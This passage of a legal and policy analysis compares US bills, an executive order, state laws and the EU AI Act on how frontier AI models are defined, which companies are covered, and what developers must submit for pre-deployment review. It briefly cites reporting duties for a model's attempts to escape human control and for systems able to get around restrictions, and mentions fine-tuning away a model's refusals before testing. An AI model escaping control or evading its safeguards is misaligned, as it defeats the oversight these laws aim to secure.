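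S. 5061 leaves each company to judge whether its own model meets the definition. Self-assessment is quick, and the large developers already test their models for hacking and weapons skills. But it favors a company that avoids testing. An honest company can also misjudge its model, because a test understates the model's ability if the testers give the model poor tools or too little time. The bill's penalty makes no exception for a company that did not know its model was covered. A better version would require every developer above a low, easily measured threshold to run a published test and keep the results, so that failing to test would itself be a violation.

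The bill requires NIST to write rules that let a provider "contest the need for registering" a model, and rules for removing a model from the registry. But it sets no standard or deadline for deciding a contest, and it leaves open whether the company may launch the model while it waits. The contest procedure also covers only registration, not the duty to give the NSA access, which is the duty that carries a fine. A company that had persuaded NIST that its model was not a frontier model would still have a good defense, however. The procedure also doesn't address companies that never tell NIST about their models.

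### Designation by officials

If the law covers only models that the government has named, developers do not have to guess whether their models are covered. The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), from Rep. Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), takes this approach. It would require developers to report dangerous behavior and capabilities, not submit models for review, but a review law could choose models the same way. The commerce secretary would have 180 days to write regulations that set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models and developers that meet them. The thresholds would have to give particular weight to the events and abilities that developers must report. These include offensive cyber operations against critical infrastructure, help with chemical or biological weapons for people who could not otherwise make them, and attempts by a model to escape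 human control. The list is far more specific than S. 5061's "tasks that pose a serious risk".

This approach is still circular, though in a different way. A developer must report a newly discovered hacking ability within seven days, but only if the secretary has already designated the model, so the secretary has to learn of a new model's ability some other way. Regulations are also slow, because they normally require public notice and comment. That takes months, and the March model goes from the end of training to the market in three. The secretary could avoid both problems by designating a class, such as every model that scores above a certain mark on a named test. Developers would then be assessing themselves again, but against a published standard, which is a clear improvement on S. 5061.

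President Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the NSA's director decide, after consulting other officials, what level of cyber capability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The benchmarking process is classified, but developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, advises developers of models with significant cyber abilities to expect to discuss this with the government, since they cannot look up the benchmark themselves. A developer that disagrees with the answer has no appeal under the order, which creates no rights enforceable in court.

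If the benchmark were public, hostile governments would learn which abilities worry the NSA, and a developer could train a model to score just under the threshold. Secrecy does little harm under a voluntary framework, because a company that guesses wrong about whether its model is covered breaks no law. A secret threshold would be much harder to defend if companies could be fined for guessing wrong.

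The Center for American Progress describes the order's covered models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, but the order contains no such requirement. A narrow hacking model could meet the NSA's benchmark, while an excellent general-purpose model with weak cyber skills could fall short. A relative definition like the Center's would keep the number of covered models small, but a model would drop out of the law once rivals overtook it, even if it was still dangerous.

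An older bill avoided the circularity by bringing in capability at a later stage. Sen. Mitt Romney (R-Utah) and four cosponsors introduced S. 5616, the US Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. It covered a model that met three conditions:

- training took more than 10^26 operations
- the model was general-purpose, or its developer had designed it for outputs relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities
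- users in the United States could access it

The developer of a covered model then had to run a government-designed evaluation and send the results to a new office in the Commerce Department. The office could review the model within 90 days and prohibit its deployment if the risk remained too high. The developer could know in advance that the law covered its model, and the evaluation determined only whether the model could be deployed.

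S. 5616 also used a more exact measure of capability than "high levels of performance." The office had to establish a baseline for how well a person could create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without access to a covered model. The evaluation then tested for any increase over that baseline. If a chemist can find a recipe in a library, a model that repeats the recipe adds little. Because the baseline excluded help from any covered model, a company could not argue that a rival's covered model already provided the same help.

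The third condition was a mistake because a model awaiting pre-deployment review is not yet accessible to users. Read literally, the bill therefore required pre-deployment review of no models. A court would have interpreted the bill to avoid that result, but the wording "intended for users in the United States" would have made that unnecessary.

### The European hybrid

The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold to shift the burden of proof to the provider. It puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which depends mainly on whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider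 can then present evidence that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject this argument.

For models below 10^25 operations, the burden is on the Commission, which can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, degree of autonomy and number of users. After six months, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

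The presumption largely solves the circularity for big models. A company whose model was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations has to comply unless it can show why it should not, and the government does not need to test the model first. The designation power can also cover a smaller model that turns out to be unusually capable, though someone still has to notice it. The drawback is that the developer of a large but mediocre model, or of an old one such as the original GPT-4, has to prove that the model is not capable or risky enough to be covered.

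There is little evidence yet of how well the harder parts work. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but under the Act's timetable the Commission's powers to demand information and impose fines began only a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has therefore had about four months in which it could penalize a developer for failing to notify it.

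An American version could keep the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations as a presumption and let the Under Secretary designate models below it by a written order that gives reasons and can be challenged quickly in court. The power to raise but not lower the threshold would then be less of a problem, because the Under Secretary could cover an efficient new model without lowering the threshold for every older one.

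### "Precursor" traits and overbreadth

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) and Rep. Greg Casar (D-Texas) introduced in September 2026, has the widest capability definition now before Congress. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment.

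Even the definition of superintelligence, the central term, is partly uncertain. Cappelletti describes superintelligence under the bill as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower bar, requiring only that a system "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The summary also covers a system that someone can "easily" modify to reach that level, while S. 5061 does not include the word "easily".

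The bill goes further by banning systems with traits that might lead to superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, explains that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. They include the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

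Critics argue that this bans existing products. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI and can hack into computers. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' description, the bill would outlaw leading developers' current systems. It acknowledges that people could argue over the word "greatly", citing an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help with research. But the bill does not apply that qualifier to "automate".

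The ban's scope depends on whether it covers systems that automate only part of the research process. If it does, it reaches far beyond frontier models, to include the simple programs engineers have long used to try thousands of training settings and keep the best. If a system has to automate the whole process, the ban may cover nothing that exists today. The sponsors' statement about current models supports the broader reading, although a court would give more weight to the text than to a press release.

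The sponsors' answer is the bill's purpose, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presents as stopping companies from building machines that humans cannot control. Someone who wants to halt advanced development would not object to the bill covering today's most advanced models. This is a fair reply, but it does not justify the word "possess", because a university that keeps a copy of a freely available model able to run machine learning experiments would also be breaking the law. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. That might be narrower, but the drafters would have to write a new definition, because the existing bill mentions the term once and does not define it.

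The AI Incident Reporting Act uses almost the same trait to trigger a reporting requirement. A developer must report evidence that a covered model has, "when unprompted", shown that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research, if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for security. If the definition is too broad, developers would have to file some unnecessary reports, whereas the same error in a ban would make people criminals.

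### When a definition is too vague to enforce

A developer that cannot tell whether a law covers its model may ask a court to strike down the definition as too vague. The void-for-vagueness doctrine comes from the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. Under this doctrine, a law is invalid if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it as they please.

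In Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside (1982), the Supreme Court allowed business regulation to be less precise than other laws, because companies can take legal advice and ask the regulator what a rule means. Courts require more precision when penalties are criminal rather than civil, and the most when a law restricts speech. A law is less likely to be struck down as vague if it punishes only people who knew what they were doing. A company whose conduct plainly falls under a law usually cannot challenge it by arguing that it is unclear how the law applies to someone else.

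A leading developer would therefore have a poor vagueness claim against S. 5061, though the self-driving company would have a better one. The leading developer's best model is plainly a frontier model, the penalty is a fine, and the Attorney General must give the developer seven days to comply before taking action.

Under Johnson v. United States (2015), the "could be modified to exhibit" half of S. 5061's definition is more open to a vagueness challenge than the "exhibits" half, because it concerns an imaginary model rather than a real one that testers can examine. In Johnson, the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that dealt with crimes presenting a "serious potential risk" of injury, a phrase close to the one in S. 5061. The Court objected mainly that judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime and estimate its risk, without regard to what the defendant had actually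 done. It saw no general problem with applying a risk standard to real conduct.

The vagueness doctrine matters most for the superintelligence bill, where the penalty can be 20 years in prison and the definition includes the words "could lead to". Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. But requiring at least recklessness helps the bill somewhat against a vagueness challenge, because a reckless person has consciously ignored a risk. Precise regulations could also save a vague statute by giving developers notice of what it covers. A classified benchmark could not give notice to a developer that has never seen it.

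### One small model under each definition

Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 3 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practices breaking into test networks, takes another 2 × 10^23. The total is 2 × 10^24, or 2 percent of 10^26. The model finds and exploits flaws in widely used software about as well as a skilled professional, and the company wants to sell it to security firms.

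| Definition | Does it cover the model? | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, S. 2938 | No | Training compute is 50 times too low |
| S. 5616 | No | It fails the compute condition, although its developer designed it for cyber work |
| S. 5061 | Very probably | High performance at a task that threatens national security |
| June order | Unknown to the company | Its score on the NSA's classified benchmark |
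| AI Incident Reporting Act | Only after designation | Whether the commerce secretary learns of it |
| EU AI Act | Only after designation | Whether it counts as general-purpose and rivals the most advanced models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Probably, and bans it | Hacking is a listed precursor trait |

S. 5061 gives the result most legislators would want here, but the company might dispute it. It could say that its product finds flaws so that customers can fix them, and that defending software poses no risk. The argument is weak because an attacker uses the same skill, but until the Risk Board publishes its evaluations, the company would have nothing official to check its argument against.

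The European designation power may not reach a model that is very good at hacking but poor at everything else, because it covers only general-purpose models and requires equivalence with the most advanced of them. If the drafters of an American hybrid want to reach such a model, they should allow designation for a single dangerous capability.

S. 5616 came close to a workable rule for this case. Its second condition singled out models designed for cyber or biological work, but the bill joined its conditions with "and", so those models also had to exceed 10^26 operations. A separate threshold of 10^24 operations for those models would cover this model and still exempt a student project that used 10^22. A developer could avoid the lower threshold by calling its product a general coding assistant, so the government would still need the power to designate a model by name.

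## Which companies are covered, and how altered, open and foreign models are treated

If a law covered models based only on who developed them, a start-up might have no duties for the small hacking model, while a company that spends billions of dollars a year on AI would have the same duties for it as for its largest model.

The US House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act combines this approach with a compute threshold. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains or starts to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The Act then places the company in one of three tiers based on its revenue and AI spending, including those of its affiliates, over the previous 36 months.

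| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report when deploying a new or substantially modified model; report safety incidents, normally within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report regularly on risks from internal use |
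| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain an IVO and give it access to systems, staff and unredacted records |

Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. For companies below the top tier, the bill is a disclosure and audit law.

AI spending includes money for developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating any kind of AI, however the company's accountants record it. Suppose a company buys $1.2 billion of chips and writes off the cost over five years. After three years its accounts show an expense of $720 million, but the bill counts the whole $1.2 billion. The list leaves out running models for customers, and the bill has no rule for dividing costs between that and the listed activities. If the chips are used to run models for customers half the time, the company could argue that only $600 million counts, which would keep it out of the large tier.

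### Three companies near the lines

A laboratory that has spent $3 billion on AI but has no revenue stays in the lowest tier, because the large tier requires both revenue and spending. For example, Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. In the lowest tier, a developer that only uses its model internally would have to report safety incidents and little else, because the duty to publish a report begins at deployment. This is still an improvement on the June discussion draft, which required every frontier developer to have revenue above $50 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, and so would not have covered the laboratory at all.

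The laboratory could still end up in the large tier by accident, since the bill does not define "gross revenues". If it kept an average of $1.5 billion on deposit at 4 percent, it would earn $180 million in interest over 36 months. Accountants usually list interest separately from revenue, so the laboratory would probably succeed in arguing that the interest does not count. Dropping the revenue condition would be simpler. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), applies its safety framework duty to any developer that spends $1 billion on frontier AI research in 36 months, whatever it earns, and a company with that much to spend can afford an audit.

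Suppose a subsidiary earned $20 million over the 36 months and spent $2 billion of its parent's money on AI, while the parent earned $300 billion and spent another $15 billion on AI. Their combined figures are well inside the top tier, but the bill combines them only if the two companies are affiliates. It defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, in each case "through an intermediary". If the parent owns the subsidiary through a holding company, the holding company is the intermediary and the subsidiary is a very large developer. If the parent holds the shares itself, there is no intermediary, so on a literal reading the parent is not an affiliate and the subsidiary falls to the lowest tier.

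This is almost certainly a drafting mistake. The corresponding laws in California, New York and Illinois cover control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries", and the federal drafters seem to have left out the first part. A judge might read the missing words in, since Congress has no evident reason to treat a company more leniently because its parent owns it directly. But a stricter judge could conclude that the drafters knew the state wording and chose something else. Congress should add the words "directly or indirectly".

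The FRONTIER Act also leaves "control" undefined, so a laboratory and a company holding 30 percent of its votes could dispute for years whether they are affiliates. Under Ball's draft they would be, because holding 25 percent of the votes is one of its tests for control.

A third company has ample revenue and passes $1 billion of AI spending on June 10, 2028, more than a year after the bill's enactment. The bill applies its test on the first day of each month, so the company becomes large on July 1. It then has 90 days, until September 29, to publish its framework, hire an auditor and register. If most of the $1 billion went to a single cluster of chips, the company could leave the tier when that purchase drops out of the calculation after three years. Its framework and audit duties would then end, even if millions of people still used the model it trained on those chips.

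### What the states measure

The three state laws all identify large developers by revenue, not AI spending. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California law, defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same figure and period.

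New York's original test was $100 million of spending on compute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The legislature then switched to revenue, a change that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes as narrowing the group of large developers. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed that state's law on July 6, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* (2026). Both states' laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

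A calendar-year test is easy to apply but slow to take effect. A company whose annual revenue passes $500 million in June 2028 counts as large from January 2029. The state figure is also much higher than the federal one, which is $50 million over 36 months, or about $17 million a year. The following companies have trained a model above 10^26 operations and have had steady finances for three years.

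| Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | FRONTIER Act | State laws | Ball's framework duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | Lowest tier | Not large | Covered |
| $70 million | $500 million | Large | Not large | Covered |
| $600 million | $300 million | Lowest tier | Large | Not covered |
| $10 billion | $5 billion | Very large | Large | Covered |

The July bill's preemption clause is aimed at these three state laws, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. As a side effect, the third company would lose its state duty to publish a safety framework without gaining a federal one.

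Revenue is a poor measure of danger, as California's legislature partly acknowledged in its findings, which say that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. It must favor tests that a company can apply before training and that outsiders can check. Revenue is fairly easy for outsiders to check because listed companies publish it, but AI spending is harder because few companies report it separately.

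New York also exempts accredited universities in the state that do academic research on AI models. The FRONTIER Act has no such exemption, though few universities could pay for a training run of that size.

### The case for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest argument for basing coverage on the company. Its sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The definition sets no criteria for individual models.

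They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding because it reasoned at length before answering. A threshold of 10^26 operations would almost certainly have missed it, but a law that covered OpenAI as a company would have included it. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators could once find the large developers by tracking the resources used for pretraining, and that this becomes harder as companies rely less on scaling up pretraining. That is a reason to look at companies' spending directly.

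Some dangers also have little to do with any single model. A developer might hire a saboteur or fail to protect a powerful training method from foreign spies. It might own a skilled autonomous agent and a weaker model that can provide unpublished facts about biological weapons, and the risk would come from using them together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions. A lapse in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, while a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does.

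A company could divide its spending among several subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already disregard such divisions in banking, labor and bankruptcy law, and that the attempt would be obvious because there are so few frontier companies. Their argument is persuasive provided that the statute defines affiliates properly.

They respond less well to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier. For those companies, they admit, "we do not have any very good answer". The start-up with the hacking model is such a company, and a compute threshold would miss it too. The Center for Data Innovation prefers a definition based on capabilities, which CAISI would write and update. That definition could cover the start-up, but somebody would have to test its model first.

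The company-based approach has a further weakness for a review law, because it doesn't specify what covered companies must hand over. Ball and Ramakrishnan handle this well for disclosure. A covered company would report on all its models at regular intervals and before any major decision likely to make them much more capable, so nobody would need to decide what counts as a new model. But a reviewer who runs tests needs a particular version to test. A statute could require each covered company to submit its most capable model every three months, and any other model on request.

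The executive branch is considering another company-based design, according to Lawfare. All frontier developers would have to obey a self-regulatory organization whose rules would have the force of law. Developers could appeal its decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court.

Congress can base coverage on both companies and models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could cover a company that meets either a compute test or a spending test. Such a law would reach a high-spending company's small models as well as a low-spending company's large one, which is better coverage than the FRONTIER Act offers.

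### Models that someone has altered

Suppose a medical software company downloads the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it on clinical notes with another 10^21, or 1/200,000 of the original amount. The FRONTIER Act's cumulative count covers fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", without specifying who must have trained the earlier model. The text can be read to mean either that the company has now trained a frontier model and must publish a report before selling it, or that only the company's own operations count and it has no obligations.

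An amendment in the Illinois General Assembly expressly addressed people who produce a "modified or derivative version" of a frontier model, but the enacted law omits the clause. Ball's draft makes anyone who fine-tunes a model the developer of the result, though its spending threshold exempts small firms. Under the European Commission's more precise guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally takes on the provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In this example, that would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations.

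An American law could adopt the European fraction and leave the original developer responsible for changes below it. The government could enforce the duty against any business that sells a heavily modified model under its own name, but would have little success against someone who uploads one anonymously.

Merging is harder to fit into the definitions. An engineer can average the weights of two fine-tuned models that share an ancestor and get a model with some of the skills of both, in minutes and with almost no computation. Merging appears in the FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders but not in its definition of a frontier model, so a company that merges two models could argue that it has trained nothing. The statute should treat whoever deploys the merged model as its developer and count the compute of each ancestor once. This rule would be enforceable against companies, but a hobbyist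 can merge models on a home computer without anyone noticing.

When a developer alters its own model, any duty to report clearly falls on the developer, but it is not always clear when that duty applies. The FRONTIER Act requires another report for a "substantial modification", a term that concerns how the developer deploys the model. More reinforcement learning that doubled the model's hacking skill might therefore not qualify if customers still used the model through the same service. The regulator could call the result a new model, but the bill does not define "new".

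The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria for what counts as a substantial modification. Large developers would decide whether a change meets those criteria by following a process in their own frameworks. Developers in the lowest tier have no framework, so they would have to rely on the criteria alone. A sensible rule would require a new submission whenever a change to a model's weights, tools or reasoning time raised its score on a named test by a set amount.

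### Open-weight releases

A developer that posts a model's weights on the internet cannot take them back. It can delete its own copy, but people who have already downloaded the file can keep it and pass it on.

The original developer would have to make the submission, and the government can enforce that duty only before the release. The FRONTIER Act gets part of this right. It counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, and it lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification. A company that has sold access to a model for a year would therefore need a new report to release the weights, but the bill lets it publish that report "concurrently with" the release. That is tolerable for a model on the company's own servers, because the company can switch the model off if a reader finds a serious problem. For open weights, the report would come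 too late to prevent any harm.

A review law should set a longer waiting period for open-weight models. After a release, a fine might deter the next developer, and an emergency order could bind the company and those acting in concert with it, but neither would bring back the copies. The reviewer should also test the model as an attacker would use it, after some further training to remove its refusals, because the public can easily do the same.

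### Foreign models

The FRONTIER Act covers a foreign developer if it is "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and has no other provision about companies abroad. That phrase covers a Chinese company that sells customers in Ohio access to its model. But in Morrison v. National Australia Bank (2010), the Supreme Court held that federal statutes apply only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and that a general reference to foreign commerce is not clear enough. Courts would therefore probably enforce a duty to publish a report before selling to Americans, because the sale happens in the United States, but not a duty that begins when a company trains a model in Hangzhou or uses it there internally.

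The spending test might favor foreign companies. It counts only amounts "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce", which in American law means commerce among the states or between the United States and other countries. A Chinese laboratory that spent $12 billion on Chinese chips, staff and electricity could claim that none of that spending counts. If so, it would be in the lowest tier, while an American rival with the same budget and enough revenue would need an IVO. An American company would not get the same advantage by training in Norway, because its payments to Norwegian suppliers are foreign commerce.

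A foreign developer that sells directly to Americans would itself have to submit its model for review. If it refused and had no American assets, collecting a fine would be difficult, because foreign courts rarely enforce another country's penalties. Congress dealt with a similar problem in its 2024 law on TikTok by putting the main penalties on the app stores and hosting companies that distribute the app. A review law could likewise bar American cloud companies and app stores from carrying a covered model whose developer had not submitted it.

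Foreign open-weight models need a different rule because an American company can host one without any contact with its developer. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes its models' weights, so any cloud company can offer the models to customers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the host has no obligations because it didn't train the model. DeepSeek-V3 would fall outside the bill anyway, because using 37 billion parameters per token and training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the threshold. A larger successor could exceed the threshold, but a company that only hosted it would still have no obligations under the bill.

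The New York and Illinois laws contain a possible answer, perhaps by accident. Both forbid large frontier developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but their penalty clauses apply to "any person" who operates one without a statement on file. A regulator could try to use those words against a host. The host could reply that the rest of the section places the duty on large frontier developers, and that a penalty clause does not extend it to anyone else. The host would have a good chance of winning.

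Product safety law does this more clearly. The Consumer Product Safety Act treats an importer as a manufacturer, so an American company is responsible for a foreign toy it imports. A review law could similarly require the first American company to commercially offer a foreign model to submit it for review. That company has the weights and can give a reviewer access to them, but it lacks the training records and the developer's internal test results, so the law would have to require less of it. The government could enforce this duty against large cloud companies because they have American assets and customers to lose. The duty would not apply to someone who downloads the weights from a foreign website and runs the model on privately owned chips.

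## What must be submitted, to whom and when

Once a law covers the company's March model, the company needs to know what triggers its duty to submit, what it must submit and to whom, and whether it may launch before the review is finished. The bills differ widely on these points. The table applies each bill to a launch planned for June 15 and includes the lapsed S. 5616 for comparison.

| Bill | Reviewer | What the company provides | When | Launch without an answer? |
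|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5061 | NSA | Weights and the software to run them | By May 25 | Yes |
| S. 2938 | Energy Department | Whatever the department needs, including code, weights and training data | On request, from the start of training | Yes, if it has met every request |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | IVO | Access to records, staff and systems | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | Yes |
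| S. 5616 | Commerce Department | Results of its own evaluation, and other materials on request | Before deployment, with no minimum notice | Yes, unless the department has prohibited it |

### Weights for the NSA

Under the U.S. Senate's S. 5061, the company must give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to the model, "including model's weights, configuration files, runtimes, or software libraries" needed to operate it. A runtime is the program that loads the weights and does the calculations. The weights are easy to move, since the March model's 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 800 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Running the model is harder because it takes at least ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

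The word "or" in that list is a drafting mistake, because a company could claim that handing over the configuration files alone is enough. The argument is weak, since the sentence requires access to the model itself, and the law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), reads the list as requiring all four items. Changing "or" to "and" would make that clear. The list also omits the company's own test results, so the NSA might spend its three weeks rediscovering problems the company already knows about.

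The company must give access at least 21 days before it "introduces into interstate or foreign commerce" the model, a phrase the bill doesn't define. If ten paying customers try the model on June 1, the deadline is probably May 11. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, sharing a model with outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it is not deployment. Outside testers need that exception, but a developer could also describe a preview for thousands of customers as an evaluation.

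In return for access, the NSA shares guidance on threats to the model and on how foreign actors might use it for hacking, weapons design or surveillance. The company does not have to follow the guidance. The law firm King & Spalding calls the arrangement "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The firm adds that the bill has no process for resolving disagreements over test results and does not explain how companies would take part in a classified review. An engineer without a security clearance might therefore receive advice too vague to act on.

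S. 5061 would also create a secure test-bed where operators of critical infrastructure, and the companies that supply their software, could try a model against their own systems before its release. This may be the most useful part of the bill for models that are good at hacking, because a hospital, for example, could repair a flaw before the public gets a tool that finds it.

Warner's later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, would create an AI Safety Board and require access 45 days before release, or by May 1 for the March model. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner asked the Senate on September 29 to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Cruz objected, and a single objection defeats such a request.

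### Whatever the Energy Department asks for

US Senate bill S. 2938 lets the Energy Department request a model's code, training data, weights, "interface engine" and details of its training and architecture. "Interface engine" is probably a slip for "inference engine", the software that runs a model.

An official can use the architecture and the number of training tokens to repeat the compute calculation and check whether the model crossed 10^26 operations. The training data can show whether the model was trained on the test questions, which would make its scores meaningless. But at about four bytes a token, the March model's 40 trillion tokens come to 160 terabytes, 200 times the size of its weights, so a reviewer would do better to search the data on the company's computers.

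The bill limits requests to materials "necessary to carry out the program". This limit is loose because the program's tasks include advising Congress on superintelligence and "potential nationalization", and almost anything a developer owns could be relevant to that advice.

A developer comes under S. 2938 as soon as it takes "steps to initiate a training run", so the department could ask for plans before a model exists. The developer might object that the bill covers only a system that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and that no such system exists halfway through training. The department would probably win, because the developer's reading would leave the words about initiating a run with no effect.

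The bill bans a company from deploying a model unless the company is taking part in the program and has met the department's requests. It sets no deadline for the department to finish its tests. A company can launch an untested model if the department requests nothing, but if the department sends a new request every week, the company can never be sure that it may launch. In that case the bill works like a licensing requirement, even though it contains no approval step.

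The deployment ban takes effect on enactment, but the department then has 90 days to set up the program. Taken literally, this means nobody could launch a covered model in the meantime, because there would be no program to take part in. Congress should specify that the ban begins when the program opens.

Testers would have to attack the model at least as hard as they expect real attackers to, and the company would receive a formal report on the risks they evaluated. Even a very bad report would not stop the launch. The report's main use would be to inform Congress, which would receive a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment and updates every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

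### The IVO's six-month cycle

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act (the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, 2026), the government does not receive the model. An IVO may test the model where the assessment reasonably requires it, because its right of access to a top-tier company's "systems" is broad enough to include the model. The bill does not require these tests, but the Under Secretary could insist on them through licensing, because each applicant must submit its proposed methods and the Under Secretary must find them adequate.

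The IVO judges whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A risk is catastrophic if it could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack.

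Suppose a model has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $200 million a year. If the model brings benefits of $5 billion a year, they far exceed the expected loss, although many people would find those odds unacceptable. The bill has no rule on whether an IVO should give extra weight to very large disasters, so two IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

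Suppose the IVO sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary on July 1. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the next steps are:

- July 15: the company tells the IVO what it has done, or plans to do, about the recommended corrections.
- July 22: the IVO gives the company a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
- July 31: the company sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the IVO's report.
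- January 1: the IVO's next report is due.

The company may refuse to adopt the corrections, but if it does, the IVO's unfavorable opinion still goes to the Under Secretary, who can also demand the unredacted report and its supporting materials. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who may issue an emergency order.

This cycle suits a review of a company's procedures better than a review of a new model. If the previous report arrived on January 1, the company can finish training in March, use the model internally in April and start selling it on June 15, before the July report. The IVO must file an extra report within seven days if it determines that new capabilities have invalidated an earlier favorable finding, and the Under Secretary can order an assessment at any time, but both safeguards depend on someone noticing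 a problem before the launch. The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use could also come too late, because if the company files one at the end of March, the next is due at the end of June, two weeks after the model goes on sale.

The simplest fix is to require an additional IVO report on each new frontier model before its release. The bill already lets IVOs report more often than every six months, so this would not require a new kind of reviewer.

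### Which event should start the duty

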